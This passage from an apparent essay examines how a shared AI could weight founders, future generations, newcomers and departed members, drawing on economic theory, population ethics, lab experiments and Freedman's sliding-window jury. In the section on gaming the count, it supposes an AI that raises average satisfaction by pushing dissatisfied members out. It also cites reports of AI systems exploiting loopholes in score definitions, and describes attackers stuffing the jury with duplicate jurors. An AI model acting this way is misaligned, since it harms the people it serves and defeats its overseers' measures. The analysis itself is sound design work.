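Harsanyi's theorem implies that, under the second and third conditions, the planner's objective is a weighted sum over all people in all generations, with every weight positive. The planner then needs weights that give this sum a constant discount factor. Suppose Alice has a discount factor of 0.5, Bob has one of 0.9, and the planner wants to use 0.95. If Bob has a weight of 1, his concern for the next period gives it a value of 0.9. His child cares about that period in full, so a weight of 0.05 for the child brings the total to 0.95. The period after that should count for 0.95², or 0.9025. Bob contributes 0.81 and his child contributes 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the grandchild needs a weight of 0.0475. The same steps give the weights in Alice's family.

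| | Alice's family | Bob's family |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of each member | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Founder's weight | 1 | 1 |
| Child's weight | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Grandchild's weight | 0.4275 | 0.0475 |

Each family's sum now has a discount factor of 0.95, so the planner can add the two sums in any proportion and the total will have the same factor. Feng and Ke first combine people who share the same tastes, as within a family, and only then combine the families. This order avoids the result of Mongin's theorem, under which an aggregate can end up adopting one individual's beliefs or tastes. The theorem would otherwise seem to apply here, with periods in place of uncertain events and discount factors in place of probabilities.

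The method fails if the planner uses a factor of 0.8. Bob himself already values the next period at 0.9, so his child would need a weight of −0.1 to bring the total down to 0.8. The planner would treat whatever is good for Bob's child as bad. To avoid this, the planner has to be more patient than Bob, the most patient person in the model. Feng and Ke prove that this holds whenever people's tastes are different enough that nobody's utility function is a combination of the others'. If everyone wants the same things, only the overall total for each period matters, so a planner that gives most of the weight to Alice's family can use any factor above 0.5.

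In the debate over climate policy, Nicholas Stern used a discount rate close to zero, and William Nordhaus objected that Stern's conclusions do not hold at market rates. Feng and Ke read their theorem as support for a rate close to zero, but whether it supports one depends on who is in the group. If nobody is more patient than Bob, a discount factor of 0.91 satisfies all three conditions.

The third condition also protects future people less than it seems to. With a discount factor of 0.900001, Bob's child would have a weight of one millionth and would still count as included. This does no harm in the model, because Bob cares about his child's period and the child shares his tastes. If the child wanted something else, the AI would follow Bob's wishes for that period almost entirely. Feng and Ke cite some economists who would leave people's concern for their descendants out of the sum, in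 which case Bob's child would need a direct weight of 0.95.

The founders also cannot be sure that a birth will change nothing. Suppose they build an AI with a discount factor of 0.95, and Bob's child has one of 0.97. Once Bob's generation is gone, the AI is less patient than someone it serves and no longer meets the conditions. Feng and Ke can relax the assumption that children take after their parents, but the founders would still have to set the AI's patience high enough for people they know nothing about.

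### Weighting people by date of birth

In that model one generation replaces another. Real generations overlap, so at any moment an AI has to divide resources between people of different ages. Calvo and Obstfeld (1988) examined how a planner should do this in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes*. They had set out the problem of weights at length in an earlier paper, *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes* (1985).

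Suppose Ann lives in periods 1 and 2, and Ben lives in periods 2 and 3. In period 2, the AI has a cake to divide between them. As before, a whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. People discount their own futures. Seen from birth, a benefit in the second half of life counts 0.4 times as much as the same benefit in the first half. The AI gives the two lifetimes equal weight.

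In period 1, before Ben is born, the AI plans what to do with the cake. Ann will be in the second half of her life, so her share counts at 0.4. Giving Ben the whole cake scores 30, splitting it scores 0.4 × 20 + 20 = 28, and giving Ann all of it scores 12, so the AI plans to give it to Ben.

In period 2, Ben is born. If the AI now measures everyone's prospects from the present, Ann's share of the cake is no longer in the future, so its weight rises from 0.4 to 1. Splitting the cake scores 40 and giving it to Ben scores 30, so the AI abandons its plan and splits it. The plan changes only because time has passed, since nobody's wishes have changed and the AI has learned nothing new.

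Calvo and Obstfeld solve this by measuring each person's utility from birth, including people already alive. Ann's share of the cake then has a weight of 0.4 in both periods, and the AI keeps to its plan. They admit that this may seem unnatural, since the planner cares about the welfare living people will have from now on. But a planner that treats the living and the unborn differently has a reason to change its plans for the unborn once they are born.

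Their proof that the plan remains optimal is short. With utilities measured from birth, today's objective equals the objective at any later date plus terms for what happened in between. Nothing can change those terms by that later date, so the rest of the plan is still the best choice, for the same reason as in the founders' contract.

Other ways of updating the list of people don't have this property. Paul Samuelson proposed a criterion that counts only people born after the plan begins. A planner that reapplies this criterion in each period gives the old nothing, whatever it had planned for them. Calvo and Obstfeld also considered treating everyone alive as if they had just been born, but this generally leads the planner to break its plans too.

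Weighting by date of birth doesn't settle how much later people count, so founders could include everyone from the start and still give later generations very little weight. In the example, Ann gets no cake because Ben's lifetime has the same weight as hers. If the AI instead gave each new generation 0.4 of the weight of the one before, Ann's and Ben's shares in period 2 would both count at 0.4, and it would plan to split the cake and then do so. Both schedules are consistent. If weights fell by 1% for each later year of birth, someone born a century after the founding would have about 37% of a founder's weight, or about 5% if they fell by 3%.

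If they accept such a schedule, planning becomes simpler. Calvo and Obstfeld show that the planner can first decide total consumption at each date, then separately decide how to divide each total among those alive. They also found that, even with the right weights, a government may abandon its plan if it has to impose the same tax or transfer on everyone alive. A shared AI that had to treat old and young identically could face the same difficulty.

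### When the AI affects who is born

Feng and Ke assume that every generation has the same number of people, and Calvo and Obstfeld assume that every newborn group is the same size. But a shared AI's own policies can change the number of births, so the founders can't list everyone it will serve.

They can still give the AI a rule for comparing populations. Suppose it has to choose between three policies for the next generation. Well-being is measured on a scale where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The total rule adds up everyone's well-being, and the average rule divides that total by the number of people. A critical-level rule subtracts a fixed critical level, here 2, from each person's well-being before adding up the results, so an extra person improves the outcome only if their well-being is above 2.

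| Policy | People (millions) | Well-being of each | Total (millions) | Average | Total above a critical level of 2 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Medium | 20 | 8 | 160 | 8 | 120 |
| Large | 60 | 3 | 180 | 3 | 60 |

The AI would choose the large population under the total rule, the small one under the average rule and the medium one under the critical-level rule. It would choose the medium one for any critical level between 0.5 and 6, and the small one for any level above 6.

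Two conventions that make no difference with a fixed membership matter a great deal once the AI can affect the number of members. The first is that the weights add up to one. If there are always ten members, dividing the sum of their utilities by ten changes no decision. If the number can vary, rescaling equal weights to add up to one turns the total rule into the average rule. The second is the choice of zero on the utility scale. Subtracting 2 from everybody's utility now has the same effect as setting a critical level of 2. The founders therefore have to agree on how good a life must be before creating it counts as an improvement, and people disagree deeply about that.

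Each rule also has consequences that most people find hard to accept. Under the total rule, two billion people with a well-being of 0.1 each would score 200 million, more than any of the three policies, although their lives would be barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

The average rule avoids it but has a worse problem. Adding ten million people with a well-being of 6 to the small population lowers the average from 10 to 8. Adding one million people with a well-being of −5 lowers it only to about 8.6, so an AI following the rule would create a million miserable people rather than ten million with good lives. A critical-level rule can lead to a similar choice. With a level of 2, adding ten million people at 1 lowers the total by ten million points, while adding one million people at −5 lowers it by seven million.

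*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* gives a formal argument for the total rule, deriving it from more basic premises. But two founders who reject the repugnant conclusion could reasonably reject one of those premises. They might also choose a low critical level and accept that it sometimes gives bad answers, particularly if they expect the AI to face choices like the one in the table more often than choices involving billions of barely tolerable lives.

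If the members are states, the founders have to decide whether a state's weight should grow with its population. Suppose states A and B have equal weights and A's population doubles. If the weights stay the same, each citizen of A has half as much influence on the AI's objective as before. If the weights follow population, each state can gain influence by raising its birth rate, and the AI's own family policy shifts the balance of influence between the states.

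Even when the number of people is fixed, the AI's choices affect which people exist. Suppose it can conserve a country's soil and water or let the present generation use them up. The choice would affect where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would be a different child, so after a century or two there might be nobody alive who would have existed under the other policy. People born into the depleted country would have worse lives than the people who would have lived there otherwise. But if their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. It seems wrong to use up the soil and water, yet it is hard to name anyone this harms. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

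The non-identity problem affects intergenerational Pareto because someone who exists under only one of two policies can't straightforwardly prefer one to the other. Feng and Ke's model avoids this by treating each person as a position in a family tree, so "Bob's grandchild" has the same utility function whoever that grandchild turns out to be. The three population rules also avoid it, because they compare levels of well-being regardless of whether the same people exist. All three rank twenty million people at well-being level 8 above a different twenty million at level 6. The founders could therefore deal with the problem by giving weight to whoever comes to exist. But they would have to give up the idea that the AI owes something to particular future individuals, each of whom could complain if it did badly by them.

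### Who speaks for people who can't report their values

An objective that includes future people also needs to specify what they want. Calvo and Obstfeld give everyone the same utility function, whatever their date of birth. This assumption is probably close enough for goods like clean water, which people will still need in a hundred years, but it's a poor guide to how they will want to be governed or what they will think of the AI.

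Beliefs are also a problem, because unborn people, like the third state, have made no predictions for the founders' updating rule to use. If the founders make predictions on their behalf, a bad guess could remove most of the unborn people's weight before any of them is born. It would be safer to exempt their weights from the rule, or to have the AI judge everyone's interests by one common set of beliefs.

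The founders could also appoint living people as proxies to argue or vote for those who come later. Two laboratory experiments are relevant to this idea, although in one of them nobody represents future people.

In the 2014 study *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues had groups of five people take units from a common pool of 100, with a limit of 20 per person. The pool refilled for another group if the total taken was 50 or fewer; otherwise it did not, and all later groups got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and later groups had no way to reward or punish earlier ones.

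When people decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were refilled, and none was still available to a fourth. In another 20 games, each person voted on how much to take and everyone received the median vote. All 20 pools lasted until the games ended.

Most of this difference can come from the voting rule alone. Two people who each take 20 units can ruin the pool even if the other three take 10, but in a vote those three can overrule them. If each person independently had a 68% chance of choosing a fair share, all five would do so about 15% of the time, but at least three would do so about 81% of the time. People also chose a fair share more often when they voted, with 88% doing so. Hauser and colleagues think this was partly because nobody had to worry that the others would take more.

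The result held up fairly well when being generous meant giving up more, although lowering the limit by ten units reduced a pool's chance of survival by 14.6%. It didn't hold up when the vote bound only three of the five people. In simulations based on the participants' decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

The experiment is good evidence that a binding vote lets a generous majority restrain a few selfish people. It is weak evidence for proxies, because the later groups had no representative and benefited only from other people's goodwill. A selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool. And nobody had to work out what the later groups wanted, because everyone knew they wanted more units.

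Kamijo and colleagues (2017) did appoint representatives. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as the first experiment to show that doing so could make outcomes fairer between generations. The participants were 180 students at a Japanese university, in chains of five three-person groups. Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to split the one it chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen, which cut both of the next group's options by 900 yen, or 2,700 yen, which left them unchanged. Later groups faced the same kind of choice.

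In seven of the twelve chains, one person in each group was told to negotiate for the groups that would follow. These representatives still received a share of their own group's money, so they had a financial reason to neglect the role. Groups with a representative chose the sustainable option 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one.

The representatives seem to have persuaded others as well as voting themselves. Among the other members of their groups, 54% ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative. The effect was concentrated in groups where at least one person had scored as less generous on a questionnaire. When all three members were generous, about half the groups chose the sustainable option with or without a representative. Proxies may therefore help where a vote alone would fail.

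The representatives weren't fully reliable, however. About 30% of those whose final opinion was recorded favoured the option that took money from later groups. The sample was also small, and the sixty decisions weren't independent, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. They could also see members of the next group in the waiting room, whereas people deciding today can't see those who will be born a century from now.

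Later studies have had mixed results. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had each person imagine being in the next generation before deciding, instead of using a representative. Kuo and colleagues report that this made people 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option. In their own survey of 950 people in Taiwan, a similar exercise raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a policy without one by 11%, although respondents were stating a preference and didn't have to pay the tax. They also cite a study in Bangladesh in which representatives made a difference in rural areas but had little effect in cities, and another in which imagining future generations didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

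*Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* provides the most worrying evidence for the case of two rival states, from two experiments with a similar game. People chose the sustainable option more often when they believed that future members of their own group would benefit, and chose more selfishly when the benefits would go to another group. The second experiment, with 1,781 participants, found this pattern between Japan and China. If state A appoints all the proxies, they may speak mainly for A's grandchildren. If the two states each appoint their own, nobody will speak for the third state's descendants.

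In these games, every proxy knew that later groups would want more money. A proxy for real future people would have to guess their values, and those people couldn't correct the guess or dismiss the proxy. The problem is harder when the AI's choice affects who exists. Under the large policy in the table, sixty million people would have lives worth living, but most of them would never exist under the small one. Someone has to decide whether their proxy should argue for them to be born or only for them to have good lives if they are, which again means choosing between population rules.

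Proxies would also need the power to block changes. If the founders can amend the contract whenever they all agree, they can remove the unborn from it, and no unborn person can object. A veto would prevent this only if the founders couldn't replace the proxies with more agreeable ones. The alternative is to build the AI to refuse such amendments, but then the founders' guesses about future people stay in force even if they turn out to be wrong.

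## Recomputing the weights from whoever is present

The operators of a shared AI could wait until future members arrive and ask them what they want, instead of having a proxy guess beforehand. On this view, the AI answers to its current members. The child born in year ten gets a say once it is old enough to have opinions, and the third state gets one when it joins, so the founders don't have to settle either share in advance.

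Rachel Freedman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses an imaginary history to argue that an AI's values should be updated regularly. In it, the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 for a summer project on AI built a system aligned with the values of their time, and people came to use it as widely as they use language models today. We would now find its values repressive, and its constant use would have slowed the moral changes that led us to see them that way. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a method for keeping a system's values current without retraining it, because Freedman expects developers to postpone updates that cost too much.

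### A jury of modelled people

The method needs a model of each person's values that is easy to build. Freedman assumes that people's preferences differ along a small number of dimensions. A large initial survey produces a set of "reward bases", each of which scores any answer the AI might give on one dimension. A short list of numbers, one for each basis, then describes each person. Freedman calls these numbers weights, but "coefficients" is clearer here because they describe a person's tastes, not their share in the AI's decisions.

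Her experiment uses six bases from a questionnaire in moral psychology: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. One question is whether the law should punish blasphemy. Answering yes, because blasphemy defiles the whole commonwealth, scores −1 on care, 1 on proportionality, 1 on authority, 2 on purity and 0 on the rest. The average 16th-century traditionalist in the experiment has coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2 on those four bases, so the answer is worth −0.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.9 to them. The average 21st-century progressive has coefficients of 1.2, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, so the same answer is worth −2.6 to them.

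To add someone new, the operators show them pairs of answers, ask which answer in each pair is better, and find the coefficients that best explain their choices. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough.

When the AI has a decision to make, a language model writes several candidate answers. Each modelled person on a jury ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks a winner from the rankings. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to the next answer on each ballot. Language models often produce nearly identical answers, which can't split the vote under this rule.

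Only the rankings count, so multiplying all of someone's coefficients by ten leaves their ballot unchanged. The members therefore don't have to agree on a common scale for their utilities, as they would with the weighted sum. But it also means that a juror who considers an answer catastrophic has no more influence than one who finds it mildly annoying.

For updates, the operators ask new people a small selection of the original questions and fit their coefficients while keeping the bases fixed. They use what Freedman calls a sliding window, recruiting the same number of new jurors in every period and dropping those recruited too many periods ago. Each juror has one vote, so a newcomer can get a share without the record of past forecasts that the founders' updating rule would require.

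### Juries from three centuries

Nobody has data on the preferences of future people, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. She specified by hand a 16th-century group of 75% traditionalists and 25% reformists, a 20th-century group of 50% traditionalists and 50% liberals, and a 21st-century group of 70% progressives and 30% conservatives. Individual jurors vary at random around their faction's average. The models she fitted to their simulated choices ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs correctly.

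She then drew 200 juries of each kind, with 30 members either from one century or in equal parts from all three. The juries voted on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, with ten numbered answers to each question. Besides instant runoff, she tried plurality, which counts first choices; Borda, which gives points for every place in a ranking; and Copeland, which picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests. The table shows which numbered answer won most often. A cell has two numbers where the voting rules disagreed.

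| Jury | Gender equality | Marriage | Witchcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 20th century | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 21st century | 3 | 9 or 1 | 9 or 4 |
| Mixed | 6 or 8 | 4 or 6 | 3 |

All four voting rules agreed in 7 of the 9 cases with a single-century jury, but in only 1 of the 3 with a mixed jury. The choice of rule may therefore matter more when a jury spans several generations, as it would with a long window.

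The 21st-century jurors had a third of the seats in the mixed jury, but their favourite answer was never the most frequent winner under any rule. Borda and Copeland favoured the 20th century's choice on gender equality and marriage. Plurality and instant runoff favoured the 16th century's choice on all three questions, probably because the 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the others did. The average correlation between their rankings was at least 0.73, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 in the 21st century and less than 0.1 in the 20th. An older generation that votes as a bloc can therefore keep control of a jury in which it's a minority.

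Freedman chose the groups' values herself, so these results illustrate how the method behaves but aren't evidence about how moral views have changed. The values also change far more from one of her centuries to the next than a real operator would see between consecutive surveys.

### How far the jury can fall behind

Freedman also proves a limit on the distance between the values of a sliding-window jury and those of the current population. She ignores the size of a person's coefficients and keeps only their direction, which is all that affects a ballot. On the resulting scale, two people with exactly opposite values are 2 apart. The distance between two groups is the average distance their members' values would have to move to turn one group into the other. If the population moves by at most δ in each period and the window covers ω periods, then

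$$\text{tracking error} \;\le\; \text{estimation} + \text{sampling} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

The estimation term is the average gap between jurors' true values and the values in their models. Asking each juror more questions reduces it, but adding more jurors doesn't.

The sampling term covers the chance that the jurors aren't typical of the populations they came from. Adding jurors reduces this term, but slowly. At the rate Freedman expects, halving it with six bases would take more than thirty times as many jurors.

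The last term measures staleness. Suppose values move by 0.02 per period and the window covers 11 periods. The newest jurors are up to date and the oldest are 10 periods behind, so the average juror is 5 periods behind and the term is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. With a window of one period, the term would be zero, but the jury would have only one eleventh as many members and the sampling error would grow. Operators who can estimate both effects can choose the window with the smallest total error.

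The limit applies to the jury's values, not its decisions. A very small change in the jury can switch the winner if two answers are nearly tied, and a large change may make no difference if one answer is far ahead.

The founders also keep more control than the regular recruitment suggests. They fix the bases at the start, and the proof measures values only along those bases. If later generations come to care about something that never affected the founders' choices, their jurors have no coefficient for it. The measured tracking error could be near zero even though the jury missed the change. Whoever selects the questions for each update has a similar power, because the jury won't detect a change in values on a topic nobody asks about.

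Freedman's model deliberately does not distinguish between people coming and going and people changing their minds. Half of the 16th-century traditionalists might become reformists after years of argument, or the reformists might drive that half out and bring in like-minded settlers. Both populations end up with the same values, so they produce the same jury. That may be good enough for estimating current opinion, but the traditionalists who were driven out have a serious complaint about the new decisions that those who changed their minds do not have.

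### Which changes of mind to follow

People also give different answers for reasons that have nothing to do with their values. In a study lasting at most two weeks, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

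An operator who polled the same people every week would therefore see their answers change a lot even if their values hadn't. Some of the change wasn't random, though. About half of the participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that participants may have been tired, in which case the AI should follow their earlier answers, or may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. Because a record of choices can't show which explanation is right, Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

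*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) similarly distinguishes revising a view because of new evidence or arguments from revising it under pressure. The paper is mainly about chatbots that give in to insistent users, but the distinction also applies to a shared AI's members. If state A threatens state B into changing its position, an AI that promptly updates its model of B helps the threat succeed.

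The AI itself may be the source of the pressure. In the model of personal assistants in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, assistants pull users towards their older values, which also makes people slower to adapt to changing circumstances. With the model's default settings, people stay 20 time steps behind without an assistant and 40 steps behind with one. If the assistant updates its picture of the user five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps.

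A shared AI with the same effect would make its own jury look misleadingly accurate. If the AI slows the change in people's values, the measured drift shrinks, and so does the staleness term. The jury then closely matches a population whose views the AI has held in place.

### Who pays for a newcomer's share

When C joined A and B on equal terms in the earlier example, both founders gave up the same amount of weight. But the resulting switch from plan X to plan Y cut A's utility from 10 to 4 and raised B's from 2 to 7.

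The economist William Thomson proposed a condition that rules this out, now called population monotonicity. In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983), he says everybody should contribute if supporting an additional person requires sacrifices. No existing member may end up better off because a newcomer has arrived. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) describes the condition as a form of solidarity and limits it to cases in which the newcomer's claims are as legitimate as everyone else's and the group's opportunities haven't changed.

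With a single resource, the condition is easy to meet. If A and B each have 6 of 12 units and C joins, an equal division gives everyone 4, so A and B each give up 2. The condition is harder to meet when members need different resources. Suppose the shared AI allocates 12 units of electricity and 12 units of computer chips, and nobody gets any of either without an agreement. A has its own chips and wants only electricity. B needs one unit of each resource for every unit of benefit. C has its own power stations and wants only chips.

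The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the members' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each member the same fraction of the most it could get. Before C arrives, both rules give the founders, A and B, 6 each and leave 6 units of chips unused.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before C joins, either rule | 6 | 6 | |
| After C joins, Nash | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| After C joins, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6 | 6 | 6 |

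The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the idle chips to give C as much as the founders have, without making anyone worse off. Under the Nash solution, C takes more chips and B has to cut back. The electricity B no longer needs goes to A, so B loses 2 and A gains 2 without having done anything. An AI that maximized the equally weighted sum of the three utilities would go further, giving 12 each to A and C and nothing to B.

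Thomson proved that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies population monotonicity along with four other conditions: efficiency, equal treatment of members whatever their names, continuity, and independence from the units used to measure each member's utility. The Nash solution satisfies those four, so it must violate monotonicity in some cases, such as this one. The egalitarian solution, which gives everyone the same gain in utility, also satisfies monotonicity but requires a common scale for utilities. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai's *Monotonicity and competitive equilibrium in cake-cutting* shows that common division rules also violate monotonicity in a related problem, where people divide a cake whose parts they value differently.

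A defender of the Nash solution could point out that it produces a total benefit of 20, compared with 18. But B might reasonably object to losing a third of its benefit so that A can have a windfall.

Population monotonicity works less well when the AI chooses one policy for everybody. Suppose the plans are X and Y, and B and C both like only Y. Any step towards Y, even a small probability of choosing it, helps B as well as C. If the founders' original choice was efficient, the AI can satisfy the condition only by ignoring C's arrival or by deliberately wasting some of B's benefit. The members could avoid this if they could transfer utility. B could give 5.5 of its 7 to A, leaving A with 9.5 and B with 1.5, so that each had given up 0.5 for C's share. States can sometimes compensate each other with money, but not when they disagree about religion or who should govern.

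A jury that votes has the same difficulty, because when new jurors change a result, the old jurors who were on the losing side usually gain. Most people accept this in a democracy, where a newcomer gets an equal say and nobody promises that the incumbents will share the burden equally. The founders may therefore want different rules for different decisions, with something like Kalai–Smorodinsky for dividing electricity and a vote for choosing laws.

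The condition also assumes that the newcomer brings nothing. If the third state contributes its data centres, there is more to share, and the natural counterpart condition is that no founder should end up worse off. Births are harder to classify because a larger population has to share the same land and minerals but also produces more ideas that everyone can use.

### Gaming the count

When weights depend on the number of members, members have a reason to influence that number. Suppose A dislikes the switch to plan Y and splits into two states with the same preferences it had before. Each of the four members now has a quarter of the weight. X scores (10 + 10 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 5.5 and Y scores (4 + 4 + 7 + 6) / 4 = 5.25, so the AI goes back to X. C can respond by splitting as well, which brings the scores to 4.4 for X and 5.4 for Y, and A can then split again.

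Weighting each state by its population removes this incentive, since dividing a country doesn't add people. Alternatively, the two halves could split the old state's weight. That would also remove the incentive, but each half would start with half the say of its neighbours, even if the country broke up because its people really wanted different things.

Counting people brings back the incentive to raise birth rates, although new citizens take years to grow up and may disagree with the government that encouraged their birth. If people could ever exist as software, copying would be much faster. A group that grew fivefold from 20% of a population would make up 56% of the new total, and its share of a jury of 30 would rise from about 6 seats to about 17. The operators could make all copies of a person share one vote, but copies that live apart will develop different interests, and each would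 have a small fraction of the say of someone who had never been copied.

Copying jurors is already easy, because a juror in Freedman's system is a short list of numbers. Anyone with access to the jury pool could insert the same list a hundred times. Instant-runoff voting wouldn't prevent this, because it neutralises duplicate answers, not duplicate voters. Deleting identical jurors wouldn't work either, because two real people can have the same values and an attacker could alter each copy slightly. The operators would have to check that each juror models a different real person. Freedman hopes that a diverse jury will be difficult for an AI to exploit, because a flaw in one model won't appear in the others, but copies would all share the same flaw.

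Existing members can also keep people out. In the example with two plans, A gains by excluding C and B gains by admitting it, whether or not C has a good claim, so existing members are poor judges of whom to admit. Exclusion could be hard to notice in Freedman's system because the limit on tracking error compares the jury with the population from which the operators recruit. If they never recruit from one region, the jury can match that population perfectly and still leave the region out. Freedman warns that a system like hers could appear democratic while producing unrepresentative results.

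The AI might also interfere with who is counted. Suppose it aims to maximise the average satisfaction of its current members, which is 6.5 because nine are at 7 and one is at 2. If the dissatisfied member leaves or dies, the average rises to 7, although nobody who remains is better off. An AI that maximises total satisfaction instead has an incentive to add members. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including several that earned high scores by exploiting loopholes in how researchers had defined those scores. None of the accounts involves a system changing whom it serves, so the risk described here is an extrapolation.

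Freedman's design offers some protection, because the AI only proposes answers and the jury chooses among them. But the AI still decides which answers reach the vote, and they could all have the same effect on membership. A stronger safeguard would be to judge any decision that affects membership by the interests of everyone who was a member before it, including anyone it would remove.

### Members who have left or died

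On the strictest version of the view, a member's weight disappears the moment they leave or die, but under Freedman's sliding window it can last for years. If operators recruit jurors once a year and use a window of 11 years, someone who dies the day after joining continues to vote for more than a decade and then loses all influence at once. Freedman keeps old jurors because they make the jury larger without another survey, and doesn't argue that the dead are owed a vote.

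Keeping the dead on the jury permanently would defeat the purpose of updating. If each period added the same number of jurors and nobody was dropped, then after 101 periods the newest group would have less than 1% of the votes and the average juror would be 50 periods out of date. If values moved by 0.02 each period, the staleness term would reach 1.0, half the distance between exactly opposite values. The mixed jury's votes on gender equality and marriage suggest that the older jurors could dominate much sooner if they agreed with each other.

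Influence could instead fade gradually. If each juror's vote lost a sixth of its value every period, the average vote would be 5 periods old, as with the 11-period window, but no juror would lose their whole vote at once. A juror from 20 periods ago would still have about 3% of a new juror's vote. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* discusses the work of the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a single person whose values change should similarly give some weight to their past, present and expected future selves when making decisions. His argument doesn't apply directly to a group, because a person's past and future selves belong to one life, while a dead juror and a new one may have nothing in common.

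The best reason to give departed members some say is that agreements often benefit one side before the other. Suppose Alice lets Bob use all of a shared AI's capacity for ten years, and in return the AI is to protect a forest permanently. Alice dies in year eleven. If her say ends when she dies, Bob and the newcomers can cut the forest down. Had Alice expected that, she wouldn't have made the deal, and Bob wouldn't have had his ten years. So living people have an interest in a system that keeps some promises to the dead, even if the dead can't benefit.

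A shared AI could keep its promises to people who have died without giving them a vote on new questions. Legal systems enforce wills and contracts after a death without letting the dead vote in later elections. Similarly, the AI could honour Alice's claim to the forest without considering what she would have thought about taxes. However, the newcomers never agreed to protect the forest, and enough such promises would leave them little to decide.

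A state that leaves voluntarily has a weaker claim than Alice to continued protection, because it keeps its own resources and can negotiate from outside. It may still be owed something for work it did before leaving. Expulsion needs stricter rules, because if expelled members lost everything the others owed them, the remaining members would gain most by expelling whichever state had contributed the most and received the least.

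## Renegotiating when a member could do better by leaving

A state that could leave the agreement has some power within it, because the other members know it could leave. If an agreement lasts only while each member prefers staying to leaving, the weights have to reflect what each member could get by leaving, whatever the founders intended.

Economists call this a contract with limited commitment. They have studied it mostly in workers who can quit and farmers who can refuse to share a good harvest, and have worked out how much the terms should change when someone's prospects outside the contract improve.

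### The smallest change that keeps everyone in

Suppose A and B's shared AI produces 100 units of benefit a year, which they split equally. Each could get 30 a year alone, so both stay. B then builds enough computing capacity to get 60 a year alone, and will leave unless its share rises to at least 60. A would accept any share above 30 to keep B from leaving, so B's new share could be anywhere from 60 to 70.

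Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, solved a similar problem for a firm and a worker who can each leave for the open labour market, where wages vary randomly. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't mind it, so both can gain from a contract wage that is steadier than the market wage. For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages at which both would stay. In the best contract, the wage changes only when it is outside the current range, and then only as far as the nearest edge.

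Say the wage range is 18 to 22 when the market pays 20, and 23 to 27 when the market pays 26. A worker on 20 gets a rise to 23 when the market goes up to 26, and stays because the contract will protect them in worse years. When the market drops back to 20, their wage falls only to 22.

For A and B, this rule of least adjustment gives B exactly 60. In the table, the members expect each change in a fallback to last.

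| | A's fallback | B's fallback | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the founding | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| B builds its own capacity | 30 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| B loses that capacity | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| A builds some of its own | 45 | 30 | 45 | 55 |

If B's fallback had risen to 75 instead of 60, the two fallbacks would have added up to 105. No split of 100 could have satisfied both members, so the agreement would have ended. If the fallbacks were accurate, A and B would have been better off apart. But B might have been as overconfident as the duellists were, in which case a good agreement would have ended by mistake.

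In the third row, B keeps 60 even though it could now get only 30 alone, because a lasting rise in B's share leaves A better off than a brief one would. Suppose each member's utility is the square root of its share, so that each further unit adds less than the one before, and B has a single chance to leave for something worth 60 a year for two years. The AI can keep B by giving it 60 in both years. If the AI went back to an equal split in the second year, it would have to give B about 71 in the first. B is equally happy either way, but A would get about 29 and then 50 instead of 40 in both years, which is a smaller total, less evenly spread.

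B has to believe that it will still get 60 in the second year, when its chance to leave has passed. B can believe this as long as A would lose the whole agreement by refusing to pay, because A gets 40 inside the agreement and only 30 outside it.

Marcet and Marimon (2009), in *Recursive Contracts*, express the same idea in terms of weights. In one of their examples, the members of a partnership share their risks and invest in a project that none of them could undertake alone. A member who leaves has only its own income and no claim on the partnership's capital. The weights then follow

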